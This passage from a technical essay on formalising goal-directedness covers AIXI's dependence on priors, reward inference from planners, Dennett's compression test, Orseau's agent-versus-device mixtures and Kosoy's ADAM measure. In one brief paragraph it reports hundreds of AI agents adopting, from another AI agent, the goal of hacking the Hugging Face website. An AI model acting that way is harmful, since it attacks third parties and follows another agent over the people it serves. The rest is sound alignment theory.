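- For any computable policy, some universal prior brings it within ε of the maximum score. "Do nothing" can thus be almost the most intelligent policy there is.

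Removing the prior does not help either. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy is too. If another policy acts differently from a policy π after some history, there is a computable environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts as π does and 0 forever to one that does not. The other policy does worse than π in that environment, so it cannot do at least as well everywhere.

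One standard does exclude some policies regardless of the choice of machine. It requires that, in every computable environment, the average gap between a policy's value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero over time. An agent with a special exploration rule can meet this standard, but AIXI does not. Leike and Hutter doubt that it is a good standard because it requires a lot of dangerous exploration. An agent can also meet it by getting stuck in a trap, where the rewards may be very low but the best remaining policy is easy to find.

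### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

AIXI is perfectly rational given its beliefs, whereas real systems make mistakes. If we allow for mistakes, we can build the policy into them as well as into the goal or the prior. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), ask whether people's wants can be inferred from their behavior. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skills and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy π if p(R) = π. To set aside problems of limited data, they assume that the observer knows the whole policy.

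Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because for any policy, some planner produces that policy no matter what reward function it is given. This matters in practice for a machine meant to serve a person. Drawing on earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Mindermann and Armstrong show that whatever the machine does, some reward function consistent with the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

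Mindermann and Armstrong show that a simplicity prior need not rule out the silly pairs, though one would expect it to. Their examples are three pairs that they call degenerate.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Follow π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing, so makes no mistakes |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for others | Always acts perfectly |
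| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for others | Always does the worst thing possible |

The first pair hardly describes an agent, since it attributes no goal and simply reproduces the behaviour. The second pair uses the behaviour-matching goal again. Nothing in the proof is specific to people, so the same pairs can describe a trained network. Whether the network has a goal at all is then as open a question as which goal it has.

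All three pairs are nearly as short as a compatible pair can be. Start from any compatible pair (p, R), including the shortest one. Running p on R gives π, and a short piece of code turns π into any of the degenerate pairs. If these steps add at most c bits, then

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c for every compatible pair (p, R).

Mindermann and Armstrong call a language reasonable if c is small. They concede that the result is false in some languages, such as one that represents the intended pair by the single digit 0 and gives all other pairs extremely long encodings.

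A reward function also has nearly the same complexity as its opposite. If (p, R) is compatible with π, then so is a pair with the reward −R and a planner that reverses the sign of its input before applying p. The description lengths of the two pairs differ by at most the number of bits needed to encode the two sign changes. Suppose a language encodes "pick the highest" in 3 bits and "pick the lowest" in 6. Under a simplicity prior, a rational person with a given reward would be only 8 times as probable as a perfectly self-defeating person with the opposite reward, and swapping the two codes would reverse the odds.

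Mindermann and Armstrong also consider possible repairs. Limiting only the reward's complexity does not exclude the first degenerate pair, whose reward is 0, and limiting only the planner's complexity leaves the other two. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three, but dividing the possible situations into two groups and using a different degenerate pair for each gets around this requirement. Penalising computing time does not exclude the first pair, which runs as fast as π itself. The second pair is slower if its planner evaluates every available action, since each evaluation runs π once. But a planner that can read the reward function's code can recognise its special form and run π just once.

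### Is the intended pair really longer?

The inequality limits how much less probable the degenerate pairs can be than the intended pair, but it does not show that they are more probable. If c is 50 and the intended pair is the shortest, it could be up to 2⁵⁰ times as probable as a degenerate pair under the prior. The pessimistic conclusion therefore also requires that the intended pair be well above the minimum complexity. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture this and support it with informal arguments.

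They point out that a reasonable account of a person must describe biases in detail. For instance, people offer different prices for goods after seeing irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of their social security number. An account of this bias must specify how strong it is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, between people and even with the order of the questions, so any account involves many arbitrary choices. People have also long looked for a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour without finding one.

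None of this quite establishes the conjecture. The intended pair may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, because the behaviour is complex too. The pair also contains information that the policy lacks, but this does not matter, because the same is true of any program that produces the policy. Similarly, in physics one can "explain" everything that has ever happened by taking the complete record as the initial condition and adding a law that does nothing. Like the degenerate pairs, this explanation is at most slightly longer than the shortest one, yet few physicists would give up looking for simple laws because of it.

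The parallel is weaker than it looks, because a law of physics helps to generate the record, so including it can help keep a program short, while classifying some behaviour as a mistake may generate nothing. To predict what people will pay for chocolate, a program needs the effects of the irrelevant digits and of better taste, but it does not need to label the first a bias and the second a preference, so the shortest program may well omit the labels. Mindermann and Armstrong's conjecture therefore seems plausible for people, whose behaviour probably does not come from a separate goal and planner. It is less plausible for a program that an engineer has built from these two parts.

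Mindermann and Armstrong's remedy is to add *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about what others want, and they cannot have learned this from behaviour and simplicity alone, so Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people must already share such assumptions. The assumptions need not be complicated, but they cannot be learned from any amount of observation.

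A game of poker illustrates how an agent's algorithm could reveal its goal when its behaviour does not. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds both of the remaining tens, which is unlikely. Bob has been playing very confidently, but Alice calls. She may want the money and believe the odds of the cards favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain the call. If her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, she wants to win. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she wants to lose. This inference works only if the variable we read as her chance of winning really represents it, and the variables in a brain or a trained network are not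 labelled.

### What a penalty on goals has to achieve

The behaviour-matching goal, the dogmatic prior and the planner that ignores its reward all contain a copy of the policy, and a simplicity penalty can count the length of that copy against them. A short program can build u_π from π, and another can recover π from u_π by choosing the rewarded action. The two therefore have nearly the same length, so writing the policy into the goal doesn't make the description shorter. To detect these cases, the penalty has to compare the goal's length with the policy's rather than with a fixed limit. A rule that accepts every goal under 100 bits would count the twitching robot as an optimizer, because the goal "be twitching" is as short as the policy "twitch".

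The penalty must also cover beliefs and planners. If it covers only goals, an observer can say that the robot wants reward and believes it will get none unless it twitches. The observer must also choose the reference machine before seeing the policy, because a machine chosen to fit the policy could give this strange belief almost no penalty.

Even then, description length cannot be the only test, because the shortest goal is the one that is 0 everywhere, and it rules out no behaviour. A goal should also narrow the possible behaviours by more bits than it takes to state. Suppose a system makes ten choices between left and right, which gives 1,024 possible sequences. A goal that lists the ten observed choices rules out all but one sequence, which narrows the possibilities by 10 bits, but it also takes about 10 bits to state. If "reach the exit" takes 5 bits to state and only four sequences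 reach the exit, it narrows the possibilities by a factor of 256, or 8 bits, which is 3 more than it takes to state. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy responds to these constructions in a similar way, by weighing a goal's complexity against how few policies achieve it as well as the system does.

The test also depends on which programs count as mechanical descriptions. A planner and a goal together form a program that produces the policy, so K(π) can exceed the length of the pair by no more than the few bits it takes to encode "run this planner on this goal". If every program counts as a mechanical description, an agent description can never be shorter by more than those few bits, and the test excludes every system instead of none. For AlphaGo's policy network, for example, the goal of winning gives a clearly shorter description only if the mechanical descriptions leave out programs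 that plan how to win. To include some systems as optimizers and exclude others, the test has to restrict the mechanical descriptions as well as count the complexity of the goals.

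## Comparing a goal-based with a mechanical description of the same behaviour

*Intentional Systems Theory* (Dennett, 2007) contrasts the intentional stance, in which an observer treats a system as a rational agent, with the physical stance, in which the observer predicts its behaviour from physical laws and its composition. In a third stance, the design stance, the observer assumes only that the system will work as designed. An observer can take any of these stances towards any system, but the intentional stance works much better for a chess program than for a stone. This raises the question of whether systems really have the goals that observers attribute to them.

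### Patterns that compress

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposes a test based on compression. He used one program to print six pictures of 900 dots each. The program drew five black bars and then added varying amounts of random noise. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits for any picture. For a picture with little noise, it is shorter to describe the bars and list the exceptions. Identifying one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, so listing nine wrong dots takes about 90. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient code for the exceptions needs about 730 bits, which is still a saving. If half are wrong, mentioning the bars doesn't make the description any shorter.

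On Dennett's view, a pattern is real if some description that uses it is shorter than the complete list of bits, whether or not anyone has found that description. Dennett argues that naming a picture "F" and sending only the name does not count as a shorter description, because the names must belong to a system that covers every possible picture. Such a system needs names of 900 bits, which is as long as the list itself.

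Dennett then applies the test to goals, using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, one can build a chess-playing computer on this grid with roughly 10¹³ cells. The rule predicts every cell perfectly, but the calculation is too long to be practical. An observer who realises that the cells are playing chess can guess the next move in their head by asking what would help to win. The guess may be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break it. Dennett estimates that the intentional stance usually eliminates about 90 percent of a chess player's legal moves. Cutting the options to a tenth saves 3.3 bits per move, or about 130 bits over 40 moves.

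The test does not determine which of two patterns to prefer. In one of Dennett's examples, Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated pattern and makes fewer. Both predict better than chance, so both patterns are real, and Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which is correct. A goal can therefore be a real pattern in a system's behaviour even if a mechanical rule is one too, so calling the system an agent rather than a device requires comparing the two descriptions.

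### Agents and devices as rival predictors

Orseau and colleagues compare the two descriptions by how well they predict a system's actions. They average the predictions of many possible devices and, separately, of many possible agents, then check which average gave the observed actions the higher probability. This also compares description lengths, because a predictor that gives the actions probability P can be used to encode them in −log₂ P bits, so the better predictor provides the shorter description.

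Each device d is a policy. The *device mixture* is

M_d(actions | observations) = Σ w(d) · d(actions | observations),

where the prior weights w(d) add up to 1. The *agent mixture* M_g has the same form, but its members are goals:

1. For each utility function u, calculate the value of every available action in the environment and find the best ones.
2. Assume that the agent takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and one of the others with probability ε. If several actions are equally good, they share the probability equally.
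3. The error rate ε is unknown, so average over all values from 0 to 1.
4. Average over the goals, using prior weights w(u).

When we average over the error rate, an agent that makes no mistakes in T steps gets a probability of 1/(T + 1), halved for each step at which two actions were equally good. An agent that makes mistakes gets a lower probability, because the description also has to specify where the mistakes occurred.

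Orseau and colleagues give agents and devices equal prior odds, so Bayes' rule yields

P(agent | history) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

One experiment compares the two descriptions using a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent mixture contains only four goals, one for reaching each balloon, and gives each a weight of 1/4. The method is given the map and computes the best routes.

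The device mixture contains rule tables. Each table gives the triangle's next move based on what is in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons) and which way it last moved. There are 24 such situations and four moves, which makes 4²⁴ tables, or about 3 × 10¹⁴. In effect, the mixture learns the right table as the triangle moves. If a situation has come up n times before and the triangle made a certain move in k of them, that move gets a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 4). If the triangle makes the same move every time a situation comes up, that move has a probability of 1/4 the first time, 2/5 the second and 3/6 the third.

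### Four trajectories

The scores below are negative log likelihoods in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits, and a lower score means a better prediction. The last column gives the prior odds that would exactly offset the difference in scores.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Lead | Prior odds that cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, by 28.1 bits | 286 million to 1 for agents |
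| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, by 9.9 bits | 944 to 1 for devices |
| Detour to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, by 16.6 bits | 98,000 to 1 for devices |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, by 3.6 bits | 12 to 1 for agents |

By Dennett's test, a description captures a real pattern if it is shorter than a plain list of the moves, which takes log 4, or 1.39 nats, per step. Listing the 25 steps of circling takes 34.7 nats. The rule tables do better than that, so they capture a real pattern, but the four goals do worse. The detour took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, and listing its moves takes 91.5 nats. Both descriptions are shorter than that, so the detour contains a real mechanical pattern and a real goal, as with Jones and Brown. Listing the random moves takes about 139 nats, and both descriptions are longer. The method still gives a 92 percent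 probability that the random mover is a device, because it has to choose between the two descriptions and the device description is slightly less bad.

The largest lead in the table is 28 bits, far less than the hundreds of bits by which Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to differ. A different list of goals could also reverse some verdicts. Naming the right goal takes 2 bits when there are four equally likely goals, but it would take almost 12 if the observer had allowed for about 3,800. That would erase the lead for the straight path, assuming the added goals explain the path poorly. Xu and Rivera (2024) point out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that the method has been tried only in small grid worlds like this one.

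### An agent that changes its goal

In another trajectory, the triangle heads towards one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. The device mixture scores 64.49 nats. An agent mixture in which every agent keeps one goal throughout scores 92.14, because much of the journey counts as a series of mistakes whichever balloon is the goal. Lower scores are better, and the device mixture's is lower by 27.66 nats, or 39.9 bits. With equal prior odds, the odds that the triangle is a device are therefore about a trillion to one.

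Orseau and colleagues then allow agents to switch goals, as people often do. This agent mixture scores 30.30 nats. The agent description now leads by 34.18 nats, or 49.3 bits, which puts the odds that the triangle is an agent at about 700 trillion to one. The behaviour, the rule tables and the equal prior odds are the same in both calculations, so widening the family of agents was enough to reverse the earlier, near-certain conclusion that the triangle was not an agent.

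The method penalizes each change of goal, so an agent that can switch goals does not automatically explain any behaviour. At step t, the agent keeps its goal with probability t/(t + 1) and otherwise draws a new one. Keeping the same goal for 100 steps adds at most about 4.6 nats to the description. A switch at step 50 adds about 5.3 nats, or 7.7 bits, including the choice of the new goal. Encoding a switch at every step would take more bits than listing the moves, so switching helps only if it is rare. In this trajectory, allowing switches improves the agent's score by 89 bits, which makes a good case for calling the system an agent.

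The case would be stronger if Orseau and colleagues had extended the devices in a similar way. They report no score for rule tables that can change partway through, or for devices that know their position on the map. Such devices would have to save 34 nats to match the goal-based description.

Real systems also adopt new goals while they work. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes how hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face in July 2026. The goal came from another AI agent, not a human. The paper calls the intentional stance increasingly useful for such systems, although "goal" and "belief" still lack precise definitions. An observer who considered only agents with one fixed goal could easily have classed these systems as devices.

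Widening the family of goals can also change whether the circling triangle counts as an agent. Suppose we add a fifth, behaviour-matching goal that rewards the triangle for turning right at every step. Specifying one of five goals takes log 5 nats, and encoding 25 steps without a mistake takes log 26, for a total of about 5 nats. The rule tables take 18 nats, so the circling triangle now counts as an agent by a margin of about 13 nats, or 19 bits.

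A defender of the device description can reply that "always turn right" is a mechanical rule too. The device mixture scores 18 nats only because it has to learn separately what to do after each of the four directions. If it included the one-line rule with a weight of 1/5 and treated errors in the same way, it would also score about 5 nats, and the lead would disappear. Orseau and colleagues mention a similar temptation in the case of a triangle that follows walls. One could say that "it wants to avoid walls", but the impression of a purpose fades once one sees that a simple rule for turning does the same. (The printed scores for that trajectory do not match the printed difference between them, so they cannot settle the matter.)

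### When each description can contain the other

Orseau and colleagues propose a universal prior over all programs for the devices and a similar prior for the utility functions, which avoids choosing rule tables and goals by hand. They note that such a prior includes an "interpreter" for agents, so describing an agent as a device never adds more than the interpreter's length to the description. A similar bound holds for describing a device as an agent, and together the two bounds limit what the comparison can show.

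Suppose first that the agent description is the better one. Let a be the length in bits of a program that contains the planner and the model of the environment. If we put this program in front of a utility function u of length ℓ(u), the result is a device of length a + ℓ(u) that behaves exactly like the agent with goal u. The device mixture therefore contains every agent, with 2⁻ᵃ times the weight it has in the agent mixture:

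M_d ≥ 2⁻ᵃ · M_g.

This requires a planner that can be written as a program. An agent that plans with the full universal prior, such as AIXI, is not computable, so the planner has to be more limited.

Now suppose that the device description is better, and that the device always picks a definite action. Turning it into a behaviour-matching goal takes b more bits, for the instruction "reward the action that this program chooses". An agent with this goal follows the device without a mistake, and averaging over the unknown error rate costs it a factor of T + 1. Hence

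M_g ≥ 2⁻ᵇ · M_d / (T + 1).

Devices that act at random have no behaviour-matching goal of this kind, but we can replace each one with many deterministic devices, each with a different series of coin tosses written into its program. Filan and colleagues recall that, for universal priors, averaging over random processes is equivalent to averaging over programs fed with coin tosses. The replacement therefore changes the total by at most a constant factor, which we can include in b.

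If D and G are the lengths in bits of the device and agent descriptions, the two inequalities give

−(b + log₂(T + 1)) ≤ D − G ≤ a.

After T steps, the agent description can lead by at most a bits, and the device description by at most b + log₂(T + 1) bits. The logarithm reaches only about 20 bits after a million steps. Reserving a fixed share of the prior for agents that never make mistakes replaces the logarithm with a constant, which is 6.6 bits for a share of 1 percent.

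The grid world has no such limits, because a rule table cannot contain a planner and none of the four goals can copy a table. If the triangle circled for 250 steps instead of 25, the device score would rise to about 43 nats and the agent score to about 350. The gap would keep growing with more steps, whereas with universal priors it would stop growing, apart from the logarithm. Orseau and colleagues say that the observer's initial bias quickly vanishes as evidence accumulates. With universal priors, this is true of predictions of the next action but not of the odds between "agent" and "device", which stay within the same limits however long the observer watches.

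These limits depend on the reference machine. On a machine with no built-in support for planning, *a* might be 2,000 bits, and the odds in favour of an agent could reach 2²⁰⁰⁰ to 1. On a machine with a short instruction for planning, *a* might be 10 bits, and the odds could not exceed about 1,000 to 1 for any system. This difference comes from the length of a planner on each machine, not from the system being observed.

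The bounds still allow one description to be better than the other. If the shortest program for some behaviour is a planner plus a goal, the agent description leads by about *a* bits, which can be decisive for someone who has already chosen a machine. But the lead is this large only because the method counts the planner's length in the device description and not in the agent description. If it treated both the same way, the lead would shrink to a few bits.

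*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) raises a similar worry without measuring length. The paper describes a system by the environment it supposedly believes it is in and a signal of success, and calls the system rational if it maximises the probability of success at some point. It proves that for every deterministic policy, some such description makes that policy the only optimal one. The proof attributes to the system a belief much like the dogmatic prior. The paper calls this result a kind of "no-go theorem" and presents it as a challenge to the Bayesian approach. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), goes further and questions whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents in this way, even in principle.

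The theorem shows only that a suitable description exists, whereas Orseau and colleagues ask how much prior weight it has. In the grid world, the contrived descriptions have zero prior weight, so the theorem poses no problem there. Once all programs are allowed, they are included with a penalty of b bits, and the theorem becomes a serious challenge. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework cannot rank the descriptions of a system. They suspect that the contrived ones are rarely useful and that limits on the system's memory or computing power may explain why.

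*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* concludes more generally that any such measure captures how well a formal model fits a system, rather than an objective property of the system. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) replaces the comparison of predictions with a test of whether a system's physical states can be read consistently as beliefs that the system updates and acts on in pursuit of a goal. This test requires access to the system's internals, and it does not give a unique answer either, since a system that can be interpreted as an agent usually has several such interpretations.

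### Why a speed prior needs a second penalty

Orseau and colleagues suggest a speed prior for the devices, partly because it is computable and partly because it greatly weakens the effect of the interpreter. This prior penalizes a device that imitates an agent for the time its planner takes. In Filan and colleagues' version, the penalty grows by one bit each time the running time doubles. With four options per move, there are 4²⁰, or 2⁴⁰, possible sequences of 20 moves, so a planner that tries them all adds at least 40 bits to the penalty, while a faster planner adds fewer.

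The method does not penalize agents for this time. It works out their best actions with the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of an action from the values of the situations it can lead to, and treats the result as given. This favours agents that really plan, but also goals that merely copy a device. A slow device is penalized for its running time, while an agent whose goal is to do whatever that device does is penalized only for the length of the goal. Any device that runs for more than 2ᵇ steps then has a shorter description as an agent. Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may look like an agent, and propose to "take away something from agents", for example by counting the length of the goal twice, which gives it the weight 2^(−2ℓ(u)) instead of 2^(−ℓ(u)).

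The table shows what happens to a 100-bit device that runs for 2³⁰ steps, if the goal that copies it is 10 bits longer.

| What the prior charges for | Device | Agent with the copying goal |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 100 bits | 110 bits |
| Length and time for devices, length for goals | 130 bits | 110 bits |
| Length and time for devices, twice the length for goals | 130 bits | 220 bits |
| Twice the length and time for devices, twice the length for goals | 230 bits | 220 bits |

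The slow device counts as an agent under the speed prior, but no longer does once the goal's length is doubled. The last row uses Schmidhuber's original speed prior, which in effect doubles program length too. Goal length and program length are then weighted equally again, so the device counts as an agent.

Even with the other version of the speed prior, the correction fails for short, very slow programs. A 30-bit program that runs for 2⁶⁰ steps counts as 90 bits when described as a device, while a goal that copies it counts as 2 × 40 = 80 bits. Orseau and colleagues cite both speed priors without saying which one the correction is meant for, and offer the factor of 2 only as an example.

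## Charging for the complexity of the goal and for computing time

Some slow devices counted as agents in the last example because Orseau and colleagues penalize devices, but not goals, for long running times. Kosoy's measure, *goal-directed intelligence*, puts policies, goals and beliefs on the same scale. It compares the complexity of the goal and the system's supposed beliefs with how complex a policy must be to serve that goal as well as the observed system does.

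### The definition

Let C be a measure of complexity, such as Kolmogorov complexity. Let U be a utility function, and let ζ be a prior over environments, which represents what the system believes about the world. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are some U and ζ such that

C(π′) ≥ C(ζ) + C(U) + g

for every policy π′ whose expected utility under ζ is at least as high as that of π. The score of π is the largest g for which this holds.

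Suppose a game-playing policy takes 650 bits to describe, and the simplest policy that wins as often takes 500. The table compares three ways of interpreting the 650-bit policy as pursuing a goal.

| Supposed goal | Beliefs | Goal | Simplest policy that does as well | Resulting g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the game | 40 bits | 60 bits | 500 bits | 400 |
| Do whatever this policy does | 0 bits | 670 bits | 650 bits | −20 |
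| None (utility is 0 everywhere) | 0 bits | 5 bits | 5 bits | 0 |

The policy's score is 400, the best of the three. The behaviour-matching goal fails because it is as complex as the policy. The goal that is 0 everywhere is very simple, but the policy "do nothing" is also very simple and serves it equally well.

A policy does as well as itself, so its score cannot exceed its complexity. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) suggests reading the score as roughly the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. In the example, 150 of the 650 bits do not help the policy win, and another 100 only account for the goal and the beliefs. A thermostat whose policy takes 50 bits can score at most 50, however well "keep the temperature close to the setting" describes it.

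### The wrapper objection

For a policy to score well, its goal has to be much simpler than the policy itself. Kosoy made this point in reply to a reader who objected that any policy maximises some reward with very little added complexity, because a behaviour-matching goal can be written as a wrapper, a few lines of code around the policy. That goal is slightly more complex than the policy, so g is about zero.

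The reader then pointed out that one can also recover the policy from such a goal, so

C(π) ≤ C(U) + e

for some small constant e. Whatever makes the goal shorter therefore makes the policy shorter too, and the reader concluded that the policy could never be much more complex than the goal. Kosoy accepted this for wrapper goals but not for others.

Kosoy is right about this. A wrapper goal specifies which action earns the reward at every step, so it is easy to recover the policy from it. "Checkmate the opponent" does not specify the next move, so finding it requires planning, and e must include the complexity of that planning. But if C counts only length, planning adds at most the length of a planner. The reply is much stronger if C also counts computing time.

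Counting time for goals as well as policies also solves the problem with slow devices. The 30-bit program in the last section counted as 90 bits because of its running time. The goal that copies it is 10 bits longer, and computing which action it rewards requires running the program, so the goal now counts as 100 bits. Its score is 90 − 100 = −10, so there is no need to count its length twice.

### Beliefs that contain the policy

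Kosoy originally measured the complexity of the beliefs ζ as the divergence D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ), where ζ₀ is the universal prior. This is the average number of bits one wastes by using ζ to encode observations that follow ζ₀. Kosoy expected this measure to prevent anyone from hiding the policy in the beliefs.

Penalizing the complexity of the goal does not prevent a random table of actions from scoring highly under Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. This prior gives a share ε of its weight to the ordinary universal prior, so it wastes at most −log₂ ε bits, however complicated the policy it enforces. For ε = 0.001, this is about 10 bits. Suppose a table of a million random bits lists a system's actions for its whole finite lifetime, and following it always has an expected value above 0.001. Under the dogmatic prior for this table, a policy can do as well only by following the table, which takes about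 a million bits to specify. The beliefs add at most 10 bits to the penalty and the goal of collecting reward adds only a few, so the table scores nearly a million.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* defines a later version, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure or ADAM, which closes this gap. In ADAM, the beliefs are the universal prior of some machine M, and their complexity is the number of bits needed to describe M on the reference machine. Describing the machine behind the dogmatic prior takes about a million bits, so the score falls to around zero. Kosoy conjectures that other combinations of goals and beliefs don't give random policies high scores either. The precise conjecture is that if a program generates policies from coin tosses, their average score is at most about the program's complexity.

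### Which scores depend on the machine

According to Kosoy, changing the reference machine shifts the score by at most a constant, but it can move a policy from one end of the Legg-Hutter intelligence scale to the other. For ADAM, the bound follows from the invariance theorem, and the score can fall by at most the sum of the two compiler constants. If that sum is 500 bits, as in the earlier example, the game-playing policy could lose its entire score of 400.

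Changing the machine does not affect an infinite score, because adding or subtracting a constant leaves infinity unchanged. Kosoy calls a policy with an infinite score *perfectly goal-directed*, which means that for some goal and beliefs, no computable policy does as well. The same policies are therefore perfectly goal-directed on every machine. AIXI is an example, unless it has a contrived prior that makes it follow a computable policy.

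But a perfectly goal-directed policy must be uncomputable, because a computable policy has finite complexity and therefore a finite score. Every trained network has a computable policy. For any such policy, there is a universal machine like Müller's U_bad that produces it from a one-digit program, and on that machine its score is close to zero. The classification that holds on every machine therefore applies only to uncomputable policies.

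Finite scores can be arbitrarily large. Among policies of at most n bits, there is a highest expected utility that any of them achieves for some simple goal under an ordinary universal prior. AIXI exceeds it, and computable policies can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's performance, so some computable policy exceeds it too. The simplest policy that does so has more than n bits, and no simpler policy does as well, so almost all of its bits count towards its score.

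One commenter proposed a short program that would try all small policies and imitate the best one, which would keep the scores of such policies low. Kosoy answered that no program can do this, because expected utility under the universal prior is uncomputable. A program could approximate it using some digits of Chaitin's constant, a number that encodes which programs eventually halt, but those digits would make the program longer. If the score ignores computing time, a policy can therefore score highly by containing facts that no short program could work out, however long it ran. Such a score is weak evidence of the skills a network learns in training.

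It is also hard to prove that a particular system has a high score. Chaitin showed that every consistent formal theory has a limit such that it cannot prove that any particular string's complexity is above that limit. A high score implies high complexity, so the theory cannot prove a score far above this limit either. Proving that a score is low can be much easier, since it is enough to give a short program for the policy.

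Another commenter argued that ADAM gives low scores to some very capable planners. One example is a program that approximates AIXI and consists of a goal, a general planning algorithm and a number n that sets the quality of the approximation. A short formula can define an enormous n, so the program can be very good at pursuing its goal and still be short. If the algorithm takes 2,000 bits and the formula 20, the score will probably be no more than about 2,020. The argument is informal, and it assumes that the same algorithm with a large enough n would also beat the program at any simpler goal one might attribute to the program. Kosoy agreed and expects the version of ADAM without time limits to be only a toy model.

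### Prices for time and memory

Kosoy's bounded version describes a policy as a machine with a finite number of memory states. At each step, a logical circuit takes the current state and observation and produces an action and a new state. A program writes this circuit before the first step. The complexity C of the policy depends on five quantities:

- the length of the program
- the time the program takes to write the circuit
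- the memory it needs to do so
- the size of the circuit, which represents the computing time per step
- the memory needed at each step, defined as the circuit's depth or the number of bits in the memory state, whichever is larger.

Writing the circuit corresponds to training a system, and running it corresponds to using the trained system. Kosoy notes that one can think of the circuit as a recurrent neural network. C is the sum of these quantities, each multiplied by a weight. The weight on length is normally 1. Goals and environments have weighted sums of the same kind.

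The two times enter as logarithms, so a brute-force search over n bits adds about as much complexity as writing the n bits into the program. For instance, a program can open a lock that has a 40-bit password either by storing the password or by trying all 2⁴⁰ possibilities. If each doubling of the time adds one bit, both methods add 40 bits. Without the logarithm, the search would add about a trillion.

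The choice of penalty matters a great deal for a large network. Suppose a chess network has a billion weights of 8 bits each, and a 400,000-bit program can produce it through self-play. Searching every possible game needs a much shorter program but takes far more time, about 2⁴⁰⁰ steps if there are 10¹²⁰ games. The table gives made-up but plausible figures for three ways of playing at least as well as the network, and for the goal of winning, including the rules of chess. It leaves out memory.

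| What C measures | Length | Doublings of computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Policy: search every possible game | 8,000 bits | 400 |
| Policy: train a network by self-play | 400,000 bits | 110 |
| Policy: list the network's weights | 8 billion bits | 60 |
| Goal and rules of chess | 6,000 bits | 20 |

If no other policy plays as well, the network's score for the goal of winning depends on the price of time as follows.

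| Price per doubling | Simplest policy | Complexity of that policy | Complexity of goal and rules | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | Search | 8,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 bit | Search | 8,400 | 6,020 | 2,380 |
| 1,000 bits | Search | 408,000 | 26,000 | 382,000 |
| 10,000 bits | Self-play | 1,500,000 | 206,000 | 1,294,000 |

If there is no penalty for computing time, the score is just the length of the planner, which was also the limit on an agent description's lead in the last section. A penalty of one bit per doubling of time hardly changes the score, because even an impossible search of all chess games would add only 400 bits. At 1,000 bits per doubling, the score is higher than the 200,000 bits that two large compiler constants could remove. But the network is the same in every row, and its behaviour gives an observer no reason to prefer one penalty to another.

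Kosoy also penalizes memory, without taking its logarithm, so at a penalty of 1 per bit, storing 8 billion bits during training adds as much complexity as listing the weights. Kosoy believes that raising the penalties can lower a score by at most a constant. However, an observer can still raise a score substantially by increasing them.

The reference machine also matters in a new way, because changing it can affect the time needed to write the circuit, though not the circuit's size. A machine that is a thousand times slower adds about 10 doublings to every program's running time. But a machine that squares the running time turns 80 doublings into 160, and the difference grows with longer computations. The guarantee that scores shift by only a constant therefore does not automatically carry over to the bounded version.

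Charging for time raises scores substantially only if finding good actions takes much longer than evaluating them. If evaluation takes 2²⁰ steps and planning takes the square of that, the difference is only 20 doublings. The difference is probably much greater for planning in general. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that a computer can quickly simulate an environment with hidden states, but finding a nearly optimal policy for one is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Most complexity theorists believe such problems have no fast general solution, but nobody has proved it.

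The gap is smaller than many expected for 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for n true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of constraints, each on three variables. Aaronson (2026) reports that in October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in roughly exp(n/√log n) time. The charge for such a search therefore grows more slowly than n, although it may still grow without limit.

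### Whether a high score determines the goal

Mindermann and Armstrong argued that behaviour and simplicity alone do not reveal what a person wants. Kosoy conjectured that they do when the score is high enough, because intelligent agents have well-defined goals and beliefs. In the formal version, there is a threshold score for any goal U, beliefs ζ and small tolerance. If a policy scores above that threshold both for U and ζ and for some rival goal and beliefs, then any policy that is optimal for the rival pair is also optimal for U and ζ, to within the tolerance. If the conjecture holds, someone who acted on the wrong interpretation would lose very little.

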